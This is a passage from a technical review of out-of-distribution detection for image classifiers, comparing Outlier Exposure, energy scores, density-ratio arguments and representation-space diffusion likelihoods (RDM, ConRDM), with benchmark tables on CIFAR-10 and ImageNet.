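The alternative is to supply OOD images in training, and *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives what the resulting scores estimate. A binary classifier between ID and OOD images ideally learns p(ID|x), the probability that an image is ID. This is an increasing function of p_in/p_out and so gives the best ranking for that OOD distribution. Energy fine-tuning leads to the same ranking. Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the classifier to give all K classes equal probability on OOD images, leads to a different one. Its maximum softmax probability would ideally be

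p(ID|x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

where m(x) is the probability of the likeliest class if the image is ID. With ten classes, an image with p(ID|x) = 0.9 that is ambiguous between two classes (m = 0.5) scores 0.46. One with p(ID|x) = 0.6 and an obvious class (m = 0.99) scores 0.63, although it is less likely to be ID.

Outlier Exposure is thus not optimal for the OOD distribution used in training. The next table shows why that may be an advantage. It reports FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and OOD training images from OpenImages.

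| Method | OpenImages test images | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven unseen OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 63.71% | 47.87% | 60.43% | 53.01% |
| Binary classifier, trained jointly with the class labels | 0.04% | 4.65% | 77.50% | 19.56% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1.44% | 10.39% | 65.60% | 18.59% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.46% | 9.58% | 54.05% | 15.20% |

The binary classifier is almost perfect on the kind of OOD data it saw in training, but it does much worse than softmax confidence when CIFAR-100 is the OOD test set. The usefulness of a density ratio depends on how well the density in its denominator represents the OOD data at test time. Outlier Exposure also uses evidence about the class, which depends less on the OOD training set. However, when CIFAR-100 is the ID set, the binary classifier has a better average than Outlier Exposure (31.86% against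 35.03%), so adding class evidence does not always help.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) extends the criticism to nearly all existing detectors. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. Logit-based scores instead measure how unsure the network is of the class, and feature-based scores measure how far the activation vector is from the training data. Density models measure how common the input is among ID data, which in general does not determine p_in/p_out either.

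They illustrate the last point with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 for ID data and one with mean 2 for OOD data. The density model that best fits the ID data has mean 0 and an AUROC of 85.5%. It wrongly scores inputs far below 0 as likely OOD, although OOD inputs almost never fall there. A model with mean −2 fits the ID data badly but detects OOD inputs better, with an AUROC of 92.1%, almost the maximum possible.

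Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in a real network. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to a ResNet-50's activations on ImageNet, with one component per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to ID data worsened, but detection on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from closely related new classes, improved at every step. This may partly explain why GEM, which uses the same kind of mixture, did so poorly on ImageNet.

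Another of their experiments shows a limit on any score computed from activations. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The training task did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. If the activation vectors of two groups have the same distribution, even the true density ratio cannot separate them, because it is 1 everywhere.

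To measure this limit in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on both ID and OOD activations. Even with the largest network they tested, the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible for every feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate activations that a linear one cannot.

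Li and colleagues are right that uncertainty about the class and distance from the training data are different from p(OOD|x). But p(OOD|x) has no definite value until someone specifies the OOD distribution, so a method that uses only ID data must rely on a substitute. The substitute should be judged by how well it works on the OOD inputs a system will receive. SCALE is one such substitute, and it can work well on one network and fail on another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding an explicit class for OOD images, the most direct solution, works only when the OOD images in training resemble those in use.

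### Likelihood in representation space

The most direct defence of likelihood is that earlier models measured it in the wrong space. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pixel densities mostly reflect colour, brightness and texture. The paper instead models the activation vectors of a pretrained network, which lie close together for images with similar content.

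Their method, the representation diffusion model (RDM), works as follows:

1. Pass the ID training images through the pretrained network and keep the activation vectors.
2. Add varying amounts of noise to these vectors, and train a second network to estimate the direction in which the density of the noisy vectors rises fastest.
3. For a test image, use these directions to move its activation vector step by step to a point in a simple noise distribution.
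4. Add the log-density of that point to a correction for how much the path stretched or compressed space. The sum is the estimated log-density of the original vector.

RDM needs neither class labels nor OOD images. Training takes about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the trained model scores about 1,500 activation vectors per second. A second version, ConRDM, estimates the density within the class that the classifier predicts, rather than the density of ID data as a whole. The two densities should rank inputs similarly if the classes are equally common and barely overlap.

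Ding and colleagues compared both versions with earlier scores, using ImageNet as the ID set and averaging results over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The comparison included ReAct but no other activation-shaping methods, such as ASH or SCALE.

| Score | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 | ResNet-50d AUROC | ResNet-50d FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 94.90% | 22.43% | 71.08% | 78.39% |
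| ReAct | 95.11% | 22.22% | 82.93% | 58.63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.02% | 19.45% | 88.33% | 55.70% |
| ViM | 96.23% | 18.07% | 89.22% | 52.61% |
| RDM | 95.18% | 22.83% | 83.22% | 66.78% |
| ConRDM | 96.35% | 17.06% | 84.12% | 66.20% |

On the vision transformer, RDM performs about as well as ReAct, and ConRDM is slightly better than every other score. On ResNet-50d, both do much worse than ViM and the Mahalanobis distance. ConRDM has a higher AUROC than ReAct on five of the six supervised networks, but a lower FPR95 on only three. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are harder to model because their activation vectors have more dimensions and a lopsided distribution after the ReLU.

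These results show that likelihood can be useful for detection, but they also confirm that its usefulness depends heavily on the representation. With the same procedure and test sets, RDM's average AUROC was 93.16% on activations from DINOv2 and 63.76% on those from MAE, another network trained without labels. On iNaturalist, the MAE version reached 41.44%, so it ranked plant photographs above ImageNet images more often than not.

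Pretraining may also explain some of the success. All six supervised networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many additional classes. Li and colleagues found that such pretraining sharply improves detection when the OOD images come from that collection.

The two groups disagree about whether a better density model makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 activations and found that a closer fit to held-out ID data was associated with better detection. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussian mixtures on a ResNet-50. They can both be right, because they used different networks, density models and OOD data, and the normal-distribution examples show that a closer fit can make detection better or worse.

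### What a likelihood would guarantee

A detector doesn't need a likelihood to accept the usual 95% of ID images. With both SCALE and INK, a threshold set on held-out ID images gives that rate, as long as new ID images come from the same distribution.

An accurate likelihood also makes the accepted region the smallest possible in the chosen representation. Equivalently, it makes the detector the best one against OOD inputs spread evenly over that representation. The user can also monitor the average log-likelihood of known ID images, since a fall would show that the model no longer fits them.

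The ID density does not determine what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch, which can range from nearly all to nearly none for the same ID density. It also does not give the probability that a given input is OOD. Calculating that probability requires both the ratio of OOD to ID density and the share of all inputs that are OOD. For example, when the OOD density at an input is ten times the ID density, that input has a 91% chance of being OOD if half of all inputs are OOD, but only a 9% chance if one in a hundred is.

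A likelihood can also be accurate about a distinction the user does not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an exact model of the breeds would give every dog a lower likelihood than any cat and make it seem more out-of-distribution. Those likelihoods are correct, but the ranking is useless to someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

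The lack of a likelihood interpretation is therefore a weaker objection to activation shaping than it seems. It means nobody has stated the OOD distribution for which ASH or SCALE would be the right test. For a density score, that distribution is known, but it may have little in common with the inputs a deployed classifier receives.
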